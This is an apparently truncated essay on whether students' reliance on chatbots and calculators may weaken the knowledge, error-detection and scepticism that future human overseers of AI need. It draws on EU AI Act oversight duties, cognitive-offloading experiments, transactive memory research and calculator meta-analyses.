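# Will AI-Assisted Schooling Weaken the Skills Future Human Overseers Need?

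## What overseers do and how schooling could affect them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and public authorities use it as a safeguard, and a European Union law will soon make it compulsory for high-risk systems. The people who will do this work in the 2040s are at school now, and many of them do their schoolwork with a chatbot that can write the essay or solve the equation for them. It is an open question whether this will leave them less able to judge AI systems as adults, and the answer depends partly on what the job demands.

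*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in the brain. The tool analyses each CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the same images and has to decide, often quickly, whether to accept its result. The patient may go untreated if the tool has missed a bleed, or undergo an unnecessary procedure if it has flagged a harmless shadow. A doctor who thinks the tool is wrong overrides it and changes the report. Other staff monitor the tool over longer periods. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer looks for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

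All of them are overseers, people whose job is to judge an AI system's output or conduct and to correct or stop it when it is wrong. An overseer can also be a user, as the radiologist is.

Code reviewers at software firms do a similar job. They read changes that programmers or AI agents propose to a program and decide whether to accept them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

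Even experts can find it uncomfortable to move from doing a task to checking it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

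### The abilities behind the job

This kind of checking first requires subject knowledge. A doctor who cannot read a head scan cannot tell that the tool has missed a bleed, because nothing in the tool's output marks the omission. The overseer also needs a habit of doubting, which is hard to keep up when a system is fluent and usually right. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's advice and to miss problems it does not flag. The overseer must also be able to find the fault, whether in a line of code or a patch of an image, and be willing to overrule the system, perhaps against a deadline. In an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), one interviewee predicts that doctors' ability to challenge and override AI output will matter more than the facts they know.

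Schooling can supply only some of what an effective overseer needs. Faas and colleagues list four conditions, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A school can work on the knowledge and perhaps the motivation, but it cannot give a junior doctor the authority to switch a system off or more than 15 seconds per answer.

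Overseers need to accept correct output as well as catch errors. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer has to tell real signs of trouble from noise. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who catches 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct readings will overrule the tool 64 times, and in 49 of those cases the tool was right. A fair test of error detection should therefore measure both the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers wrongly rejected, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error but be useless as an overseer.

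### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns part of this into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The category takes in uses such as recruitment and exam grading, and also AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* obliges providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

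- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

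In the European Commission's text, *Article 26* places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary, how to test for it or how to maintain it. A lawyer could argue that the duty is continuing, since an overseer whose skill had lapsed would no longer have the necessary competence, but the articles provide no way to detect the lapse. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective, including whether overseers understand a system's limits and stay alert to their own over-reliance.

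Lawmakers have meanwhile loosened a related duty in Article 4 of the Act, which used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead requires them to take measures that support AI literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers made the change partly because of the burden on smaller firms. AI literacy is only part of what an overseer needs. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes AI literacy (a general understanding of what AI systems are and how they behave) from the ability to judge a particular output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and one's own reasoning, which is much closer to the radiologist's problem.

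The oversight duties have not yet taken effect. According to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and grading, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. A pupil who was twelve when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 will be about seventeen on the earlier date.

### The worry in four links

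The Act assumes a supply of competent people and leaves schools, universities and employers to produce them. The worry about AI at school is that this supply will shrink. It depends on four claims, each leading to the next:

1. Heavy AI use cuts the amount of practice that students get.
2. Less practice lowers their unaided performance, meaning how well they do a task with no AI or other aid available.
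3. People with lower unaided skill are worse at detecting errors in AI output.
4. Weaker school cohorts yield fewer capable overseers.

Any of these can fail. AI use clearly cuts practice when a student has the AI complete an assignment and skips the work the assignment was meant to prompt. But a student who asks the same chatbot to explain one step, then finishes the problem alone, may practise more than before. And a student who already copied homework from a friend loses little practice by copying from an AI instead.

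Some practice is also unnecessary. A student who has done thirty-nine long divisions probably learns little from the fortieth, and a class that spends less time on them could work on harder problems instead. The effect on students' skills depends on which practice they drop and how they use the time.

The step from doing to checking is the least obvious of the four. Checking is sometimes far easier than doing. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 97 × 103 makes 9,991 without knowing how to find those factors, and a tester who cannot write a program can still see it crash. But the doctor has no quick test for the missed haemorrhage and has to read the scan. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) note in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people who use generative tools shift their effort from producing work to checking it. Using AI may therefore give students some practice at checking,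 though it doesn't follow that they check well. Even an expert can approve an error that she would have avoided working alone, if she has automation bias.

A fall in average skill at school might not reduce the supply of capable overseers. Radiologists, for example, are a small, selected group whose many years of training after school can repair gaps. But many overseers will be recruiters, teachers or caseworkers, who have much less specialised training. And where a job does need rare skill, a small general decline can have a large effect. If skill follows a bell curve and the job needs someone two standard deviations above today's average, about 2.3% of a cohort qualify. If everyone's skill fell by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share would drop to 1.4%, a loss of nearly two fifths. This assumes that the strongest students lose as much as everyone else, and they may not.

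The conclusion needs all four claims, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. Even if they are all true, the effect could shrink at each step. However, the same outcome could come about more directly, without any loss of skill, if years of trusting a chatbot's answers weakened the habit of doubting, even in students who know their subject.

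### Losing a skill and never having it

"Weakening skills" can mean two processes, and most of the vocabulary for them comes from medicine. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, and never-skilling is failing to acquire one because a tool did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* attributes both terms to Berzin and Topol, who introduced them together with a third risk, mis-skilling, in which a person learns a distorted version of a skill from incorrect AI output.

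For schoolchildren, never learning a skill (never-skilling) is a larger concern than losing one, because a twelve-year-old has not yet learned much algebra that she could lose. *Flight rules for clinical AI* reaches the same view about young doctors who train surrounded by AI. Never-skilling is also harder to notice. A radiologist whose skill is slipping can compare her work with her past work, and her hospital may have old results on file. Someone who never learned has no such baseline, and novices are poor judges of their own ability. In a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues, cited by Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) in *AI as Teammate*, between 95% and 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. The study predates chatbots, so AI did not cause the overconfidence, but the result suggests that students will not reliably report the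 problem themselves.

Explanations of how never-skilling would happen are still only proposals. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes three processes that Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School and colleagues have suggested. The AI may supply answers, so that students never have to develop the reasoning. Students may never learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. Or they may stop monitoring their own reasoning and fail to recognise uncertainty. Cottingham adds that few data exist and that reports often seem to contradict each other. Extending the idea from medical students to fourteen-year-olds is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

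Age alone does not separate the two processes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* observes that an experienced clinician can meet a condition for which she never built up the relevant knowledge, which makes her a beginner in that area.

### Performance with a tool and learning

Never-skilling can also go unnoticed in a school because the work looks good. If two fifteen-year-olds have the same twenty equations for homework, one might work alone and get thirteen right, while the other pastes the sheet into a chatbot and hands in twenty correct answers. The second student's mark measures performance with a tool. Learning is a lasting change in what a student can do, and a teacher sees it only later and without the tool, for instance in a test the following week with the phones put away. The first student could easily do better on that test.

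Richardson and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern: students who use a generative tool without restriction do better than peers who had no access, but do worse than those peers when they work without it. Tsim and colleagues give the example of a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note is "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggles to explain the reasoning behind it when asked.

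In many jobs, people only need to perform well with the tool, since it will be available. That argument is harder to apply to oversight, because an overseer has to check the AI's output and has no independent standard to check it against if they can only consult the same AI. A second AI system might provide one, but how far that would remove the need for human skill is disputed.

Nobody has yet followed children from chatbot-assisted homework into an overseer's job, so the evidence comes from separate studies of narrower questions. Evidence on how much practice AI displaces comes from school records and surveys. Evidence on what happens to unaided skill comes from laboratory psychology, the history of calculators and randomised experiments that take the AI away. Error detection has been studied in experiments with deliberate errors and among professionals who work with automation, and the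 supply of overseers through economic models and workforce data.

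## Laboratory psychology of handing memory and thinking to tools

Psychologists were studying what people gain and lose through cognitive offloading well before chatbots could do homework. The term means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviewed the early research and proposed a theory of when people do it. Its everyday examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and putting an appointment in a phone. Most of the experiments concern memory, which is easy to measure in an hour, so they provide some evidence on whether less practice lowers unaided performance, but much less on whether people can still spot errors.

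### When people offload

In Risko and Gilbert's theory, people compare how well they expect to do alone and with help. Psychologists call this kind of judgement about one's own mind metacognition. According to Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko and Gilbert's review concludes that people offload mental work when they believe it is more efficient than relying on their own abilities, and that they are sometimes wrong.

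People also offload more when a task is demanding. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* cites experiments in which people offloaded more when the tool responded faster or took fewer steps to use. A chatbot that answers a pasted question within seconds is fast and takes few steps.

The role of confidence is less settled. *Offloading items from memory* (Morrison and Richmond, 2020) describes earlier work by Gilbert in which people offloaded more if they had poorer memories or merely thought they did. People with less confidence in their memories offloaded more even where confidence was unrelated to actual performance. If this carries over to schoolwork, a student who wrongly thinks she is bad at algebra will hand over problems she could have solved. However, *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (Richmond and colleagues, 2024) found that underconfident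 people did not offload more often, nor did people with a low working memory capacity (the amount a person can hold in mind at once).

*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which reminders cut memory errors tenfold or more. But people tend to offload more than they need to. Suppose someone remembers six items in ten alone and all ten with reminders, and an experimenter awards 10 points for each item remembered alone and 5 for each remembered with a reminder. Relying on memory earns 6 points per item on average, compared with 5 with reminders, so using the reminders is a mistake. *Get the unbalance right* reports that people offload more if an experimenter previously allowed it, which suggests that the choice is partly habit.

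### Faster copying and weaker memory

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments, with 172 participants each, that measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of offloading in the same people. In the first, students saw a layout of 12 pictures of everyday objects on a tablet and rebuilt it in another part of the screen. They could see the model or their own copy, but not both at once. A student could study the model carefully and place several pictures from memory, or offload by repeatedly looking back at it. For half of the students, the model took two seconds to reappear, which made looking back tiresome.

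Students with instant access opened the model 3.6 times per layout on average, against 2.3 times for those who had to wait. They finished each layout in about a tenth less time (49 seconds rather than 55, not counting the wait), and both groups made almost no errors. On a surprise memory test afterward, the students with instant access put 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, about a sixth fewer than the other group's 7.1.

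In the second experiment, the researchers warned half of the participants about the test, and those participants offloaded less and remembered more. In the third, the researchers forced some participants to offload as much as possible by letting them place only one picture each time they looked at the model.

| Third experiment | Seconds per layout | Pictures placed correctly in the later test (of 12) |
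|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no warning | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| Free choice, warned of the test | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| Forced offloading, no warning | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| Forced offloading, warned of the test | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Forced offloading more than halved how much people later remembered when they did not know they would be tested. Warning people about the test nearly removed this loss, although the warned group was still somewhat worse at recognising which pictures had appeared. The warning also removed the time saving, because warned participants spent ten seconds longer on each layout, presumably memorising it. This suggests that students who want to learn can use a tool heavily and still learn if they spend the time it saves studying the material, though students who just want to finish the worksheet probably won't use the time that way.

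The loss was limited to material participants had offloaded. In the first experiment, both groups did equally well on separate working memory tests after the copying task, so nothing suggests that an hour of offloading damages memory in general.

Storing information in a tool can also help people learn new information. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) had students study two word lists, File A and then File B. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, students recalled File B better after saving File A than after closing it unsaved. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters told them the saved file might not be there later. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, repeated the experiment on paper, using a folder to save the first list or a shredder to destroy it. Their 50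 students recalled an average of 3.9 of the 10 words on the second list after saving the first, and 3.3 after shredding it.

Saving a list probably helps people remember the next one because a safely stored list stops competing with it. Runge and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, replicated this benefit, but in one of their three experiments people also remembered saved words less well.

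### Why effort builds memory

Some of the work that tools remove helps people remember. In a 1978 study by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf, some people read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to produce the second word themselves. People remembered the words they had produced better than the ones they had read, a result known as the generation effect.

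A related finding is the testing effect, in which recalling something strengthens memory for it more than rereading it does. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they could remember, with no feedback. After five minutes, the rereaders recalled slightly more of the ideas than the students who had tested themselves (81% against 75%). After a week, they recalled fewer (42% against 56%).

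In a second experiment, one group spent four periods reading a passage, and another read it for one period and spent three recalling it. A week later the first group recalled 40% of the passage and the second 61%, although the first group had been more confident that they would remember it. A student who reads a chatbot's clear explanation may similarly overestimate how much they will remember because it is easy to follow.

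Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning harder but improve retention. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that offloading less can be one of them. Storm makes a related argument about search engines in a university news article (UC Santa Cruz, 2018). He says that people who get used to Google retrieve information from their own memory less often, and so miss chances to build schemas, the mental structures that organise what they know. This is a plausible extension of the testing effect, but nobody has measured it over years.

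Difficulty doesn't always help pupils learn. A pupil who cannot start an equation learns little from staring at it for twenty minutes, and a hint might get her to do more of the work herself. Offloading harms learning most when it replaces work the pupil could have managed with effort. If a chatbot writes her whole answer, she neither generates it nor retrieves anything from memory.

### Remembering with a partner

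People relied on one another's memories long before they had computers. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a theory of transactive memory, a shared system in which each member relies on others to know certain things and remembers who knows what.

Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare a couple's shared memory to separate computers that each hold a directory of what is stored on the others. For example, both partners may know that he handles the money. When a letter about the mortgage arrives, she leaves it for him to read. When she later needs the interest rate, she remembers that he knows about money and asks him. The couple can draw on more knowledge than either partner has, as long as each is right about what the other knows.

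A directory starts from stereotypes, such as assumptions about what a person of a certain age will know. It improves when partners agree to divide responsibilities, learn which of them knows more about a subject, and notice who has had access to a piece of information first, for longest or most recently. Wegner and colleagues also mention a cruder guide, in which someone who knows that her own knowledge of a subject is poor may treat her partner as the expert because almost anyone would know more.

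To test the theory, the researchers recruited 59 dating couples and paired some people with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven categories, such as science, television and alcohol, and had to remember a word or phrase from each sentence. The pairs expected a joint test and could not talk. For half of them, the experimenter decided who should remember which categories. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each participant wrote down what they remembered, and the researchers counted the items that at least one member of the pair had recalled.

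When the experimenter did not assign categories, couples recalled an average of 31.4 items and pairs of strangers 27.6. When the experimenter divided the categories between partners, couples recalled 23.8 and strangers 30.1. (Elsewhere the article gives somewhat different averages for strangers.) Wegner and colleagues conclude that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour and that the imposed one disrupted it. The disruption is a stronger finding than the couples' advantage over strangers, which only just reached significance on a lenient one-sided test, with about 15 pairs in each condition.

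The overlap between partners' memories in the experiment matters more for oversight. On average, the two members of a pair had about 5 recalled items in common and about 23 that only one of them recalled. Pairs remember more in total when their members remember different things, but then neither can easily check most of what the other says. They might still recognise a mistake in something they could not have recalled, so the figure overstates the problem. Even so, independent checking requires some duplication, which a transactive memory system avoids to save effort.

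### The internet as a memory partner

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner argued in *Google Effects on Memory* that the internet had become a partner of this kind. They reported four experiments, and later attempts to repeat them have had mixed results.

The first experiment has fared worst in replications. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. After hard questions they were slower on words such as "Google", suggesting that not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018 for a large replication project and found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a register of replication attempts, gives a p-value of 0.45 for their pooled data, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Sparrow objected that they had changed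 the design, for instance by repeating words and using outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, adjusted the experiment to meet her objections and again found no effect. The data from 89 participants were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

Neither replication tested the better-known claim that people remember less when they expect a computer to keep the information. In the experiment behind that claim, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Some believed it would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them, whether or not the experimenters had asked them to try. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced this result, but only among people who had first had a practice round showing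 that saving worked. The effect may therefore depend on whether people trust the computer to keep the information, as the benefit of saving a file did in Storm and Stone's experiment. Sparrow and colleagues also reported that people could be better at remembering where to find a fact than the fact itself.

The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) found that people who knew more were less susceptible to these effects. If knowledge protects against them, beginners are most at risk. But people who know more also differ from others in many other ways, which may explain the finding instead.

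Searching online may also lead people to overestimate what they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people questions such as how a zip works, and had only some of them look up the answers online. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects without help. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. Adrian Ward reported in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021) that people who had answered general knowledge questions with Google expected to do better on a later test without it. The effect disappeared when Ward slowed the search results. One explanation is that a fast answer leaves people no time to notice that they didn't know it.

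Other experiments have found the opposite. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, a blog post on Risko and Gilbert's review, describes one in which some participants could go online whenever they did not know an answer, while others could only say "don't know". Those with internet access became more pessimistic about their future performance. Having to look up an answer may remind people of their ignorance, which may stay hidden if they look everything up. Using the internet therefore risks inflating confidence under some conditions, but it is too early to say that it generally does so.

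### Whether a beginner can judge the AI

If a student used a chatbot as a partner in a transactive memory system, she would need to know less about chemistry, but she would have to know when to ask the chatbot about it and judge how reliable its answers are. Most of the ways in which people build a directory of who knows what would help her very little with that judgment.

A couple can divide subjects between them, but a chatbot takes questions on every subject, so a student can't work out from any such division which ones are hers to learn. Knowing that the chatbot was trained on an enormous amount of text doesn't help her tell its strong subjects from its weak ones. She needs some expertise of her own to compare its expertise with hers. Without any, she has only Wegner's cruder guide, and defers to the chatbot because she is sure it knows more than she does. She may well be right about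 that and still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

People sensibly rely on experts whose subjects they never studied. A patient cannot check a surgeon's technique, but she can look at qualifications and success rates or get a second opinion. A student could likewise consult published test results for an AI system or compare its answer with a textbook. Such checks are often enough for ordinary use, and relying on them gets easier to defend as systems improve.

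A directory helps a person decide whom to ask, but an overseer has to decide whether a particular answer is right. A doctor may know that a tool misreads 20 scans in every 1,000. That is an excellent reason to use the tool, but she still doesn't know which 20 are wrong. Somebody also had to judge the tool's answers to produce that figure.

People can miss errors even in material they saved themselves. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko et al., 2019) reports that participants rarely noticed when experimenters secretly altered information they had stored externally. When the experimenters inserted new items, participants often remembered them as part of the original. A student who has never learned the material has even less to check an AI's answer against.

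The opposing view is that offloading frees effort for higher-level work. A class that leaves routine calculation to a machine could spend the time interpreting the results, and its students might judge an argument better than students drilled in technique. The experiments on saving files give this view some support, and so does *Saving-enhanced performance* (Runge, Frings and Tempel, 2019), which reports that saving items improved performance on demanding tasks that followed.

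In those experiments, however, the researchers supplied the next task. A student who finishes her homework in five minutes may spend the time she saves on harder work or on her phone. Higher-level work can also require the knowledge that was handed to the tool. Someone who has to ask a machine what each term in an equation means will struggle to notice that the equation describes the wrong situation. The argument for handing over routine work is strongest for people who have already learned it, such as an accountant using a spreadsheet, and much weaker for a child meeting it for the first time.

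### From an hour in the laboratory to years at school

Both sides of this argument rely on experiments that differ from schooling, so the effects in schools could be larger or smaller. A folder returns the same list someone put into it. In the picture-copying task, every participant still had to look at each object and move it into place. A chatbot can write an essay on a book the student hasn't opened, so she may process none of the material. In this respect, the experiments may understate the loss.

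These experiments may also overstate the harm. Remembering where a picture appeared on a tablet is of no use to people who do not expect a test, so they have no reason to do it. School pupils usually know that an exam is coming, and in the third copying experiment a warning removed most of the harm. Pupils also meet important ideas many times, so they may still learn later what they missed in a poor homework session.

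The participants were mostly university students, who had learned to read, write and calculate years earlier. Experiments on them can show that a tool weakens memory for new material, but not what happens when someone uses the tool while still learning those basic skills, which is when never-skilling would occur. Experiments that give pupils a chatbot and then take it away come closer to testing this.

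Risko said in 2016 that there was not much research on the long-term cognitive consequences of offloading, and more short experiments cannot fill that gap. A small loss repeated every week might accumulate, or it might disappear when the pupil revises. For example, a pupil who skips the work on fractions will need them for algebra the next year. She may learn them properly then, or she may understand less of the algebra and rely more on the chatbot. An hour-long experiment cannot show which is more common.

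## What calculators did to arithmetic and error-checking

Schools have had pocket calculators for about fifty years, so the evidence on them goes well beyond hour-long laboratory experiments. Researchers have followed classes through months of lessons, and national tests have tracked arithmetic over decades. The early arguments about calculators also resemble today's arguments about chatbots. Critics feared that children who used calculators would never learn to calculate, while supporters hoped that less long division would leave more time for mathematical thinking.

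### The dispute over calculators in class

By the mid-1970s, schools in England and the United States were trying out calculators, and some supporters wanted calculators to change what schools taught. In two influential English articles, Girling (1977) and Plunkett (1979) argued for more mental calculation and less of the standard written methods, which Plunkett thought schools no longer had good reason to teach. In 1980, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main professional body for American maths teachers, called for schools to use calculators and computers at every grade. In 1982, the Cockcroft committee, reporting on maths teaching in England and Wales, asked exam boards to let all pupils use calculators by 1985.

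Many teachers disagreed. *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin) reports that American journals ran articles with titles such as "Mini-calculators: friend or foe?", and that surveys found significant numbers of students and teachers who thought using a calculator was cheating. *Lets Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) describes resistance in American elementary schools. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) cites 1982 figures showing that fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let students use calculators in maths lessons. Ten years later, an English writer called the calculator "a failed revolution", meaning that the revolution had never taken place.

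Comparisons between countries did not settle the argument. In a 1991 study of 9- and 13-year-olds, Switzerland and Korea did very well and kept calculators out of class until fairly late in secondary school, while England and the United States had liberal calculator policies and low scores in number work. But France and the Soviet Union also scored well without banning calculators. A country's policy was also a poor guide to what its pupils did. English primary teachers, for example, were free to use calculators but rarely did.

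### Calculators alongside ordinary teaching

Researchers also compared classes with and without calculators. Ray Hembree combined these studies in a 1984 meta-analysis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which converted the results of 79 reports into 529 effect sizes and averaged them. He and Donald Dessart published the findings as a journal article in 1986. Each effect size is the gap between the calculator group and the comparison group in standard deviations. At an effect size of 0.3, the average student in the calculator group would outscore about 62% of the comparison group.

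Hembree found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching improved the average student's paper-and-pencil skills, in both routine exercises and problem solving, at every grade except the fourth. Sustained use in fourth grade appeared to damage basic skills. Students who used calculators also liked maths more and were more confident in their ability.

Only average students made the paper-and-pencil gains. According to Ellington's account of the thesis, students of low and high ability neither gained nor lost when they took tests without a calculator. The studies dated from 1969 to 1982 and mostly covered grades three to nine, with very little on the first years of school.

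The fourth-grade result fits the worry about never-skilling. American schools usually expect fourth-graders, who are nine or ten, to master their multiplication tables, so a calculator could replace practice they need at that age. But Hembree's data do not show that this caused the result, and when researchers look at many grades separately, one may come out negative by chance. Brian Smith's smaller 1997 update found no significant effect on achievement in grades four to six.

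Ellington updated Hembree's work with 53 studies from 1983 to 2000, which gave 307 effect sizes. Like Hembree, she separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not.

| Skill and students | Effect size, test without calculators | Effect size, test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability students | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Computation, mixed-ability classes | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.32 |
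| Understanding of concepts | 0.06 for all students (not significant) | 0.16 in mixed-ability classes, 0.38 for high-ability students |

The right-hand column mostly measures how students perform with a calculator, which unsurprisingly helps them calculate. The left-hand column measures unaided performance, where results range from modest gains to no clear change. Problem solving without a calculator improved slightly (0.12) across all grades and abilities.

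Two of Ellington's results are less reassuring. High-ability students who had used calculators did worse at unaided computation, by about 0.31, although the studies disagreed so much that she treated this figure as descriptive only. Students who had used graphing calculators, which can plot equations, also did worse at it, by 0.27. That difference was statistically significant, but two more studies with no effect would have made it nonsignificant. Neither result is strong, but the first deserves attention because many specialist overseers will come from the strongest students.

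Almost all of this research tested calculators as an addition to ordinary lessons. Both groups had equivalent teaching, and the main difference was whether they used calculators. For example, a class might learn long division on paper and then use calculators for some of the exercises. The meta-analyses therefore provide good evidence against the claim that access to calculators ruins arithmetic skills, but much less evidence about what happens when calculators replace the teaching.

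Many of the studies were also short, and their quality was middling. Ellington rated their designs from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.1. Researchers usually compared whole existing classes instead of assigning individual students at random. In *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, for example, four sixth-grade classes used calculators for 25 days and two did not. With only two comparison classes, one unusually good teacher could change the result. Just over 40% of the studies in Ellington's review lasted 30 days or less, though the longest ran for about three and a half school years. The studies included no second-graders and hardly any younger children, and Ellington advised using calculators at those ages only for experimentation and play.

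Only three of her studies retested students, two to twelve weeks after the lessons ended. On those tests, the calculator groups did slightly worse without calculators (by 0.14), but the difference was not significant. The most serious gap in the research for the question of oversight is that none of the 53 studies had data on estimation, the skill a student would need to notice that a displayed answer is far too large.

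A research brief from NCTM covers nearly 200 studies and concludes that calculators do not harm skills and improve understanding. NCTM had encouraged calculators since 1974, so it was not neutral, but its conclusion is close to Ellington's. More studies of the same kind strengthen the finding about supplementary use but do not show whether it also holds for replacement.

A few projects did replace written methods. From 1986, some English primary schools joined the Calculator Aware Number project, which let children explore with calculators from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods. Duffin, who evaluated the project, reported that many children met decimals and negative numbers earlier than usual and that their mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use. An Australian project from 1990 to 1994 had comparison groups without calculators and produced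 very similar results. However, the schools had agreed to take part, and their teachers had support and changed how they taught. The children also kept practising arithmetic, with mental work replacing written work.

### The decline of written division in the Netherlands

Dutch national tests provide evidence from ordinary schools over a longer period. Pupils took them at the end of primary school, at about age 12, in 1987, 1992, 1997 and 2004. *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school* (Hickendorff, 2011) reports that pupils' estimation and number sense improved over those years, while their work with larger numbers got worse, most of all in multiplication and division. Experts had set a "sufficient" standard that at least 70% of pupils were supposed to reach, but in 2004 only 12% reached it in multiplication and division.

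During this period, Dutch schools adopted teaching that built on children's own informal methods, and long division disappeared from the textbooks. Hickendorff and colleagues examined pupils' written work from 1997 and 2004 and found that fewer had used long division and more had written only an answer, probably after working it out in their heads. Answers without written working were much less accurate. In a follow-up experiment, pupils who had chosen to divide in their heads had to write down their working on a similar problem, and their chance of getting it right rose by an average of 16 percentage points.

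Hickendorff explains this decline by changes in pupils' methods and a general fall in accuracy, so it would be a mistake to blame calculators. Pupils became less accurate even when they used the same method as before, and multiplication got worse too, although the textbooks kept the traditional method for it. *Solving multiplication and division problems* (Fagginger Auer, 2016) also links the decline to pupils writing down fewer of their calculations.

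The Dutch record is still relevant to AI because it shows that a written skill can fade across a country in under two decades when pupils use it less, whatever the reason. According to Leiden University's summary of Hickendorff's research, overall performance in arithmetic stayed fairly constant over 30 years, with gains in some areas and losses in others. Pupils in 2004 may have been better than those in 1987 at noticing that an answer was ten times too large but worse at finding the correct one, and an overseer often needs to do both. There is some evidence that teachers can reverse the loss. *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies* (Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten, 2018), a study of 147 sixth-graders who were below average in maths, reports that training can lead such pupils to write down more of their working and divide more accurately.

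### Working out an answer first

Estimation helps with checking only if people do it. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites research in which students almost never made a rough estimate before calculating and tended not to evaluate their answers afterwards. The research on estimating dates from 1982, when few classes used calculators, so calculators probably did not create the habit of not checking.

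Trying to answer before using the tool might also protect memory. LaCour and colleagues describe an experiment by Pyke and LeFevre (2011) in which people learned "alphabet arithmetic", where A + 2 = C. In one condition, participants saw a problem such as B + 6 and had two seconds to try to recall the answer, too little time to work it out, before they had to use a calculator. The paper's title gives the conclusion that "calculator use need not undermine direct-access ability", meaning the ability to recall an answer without working it out. This fits the generation effect, in which people remember answers better if they have produced them themselves. A student could do the same with a chatbot by writing her own answer before asking for one, although recalling a letter is much simpler than planning an essay.

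### Calculators rigged to give wrong answers

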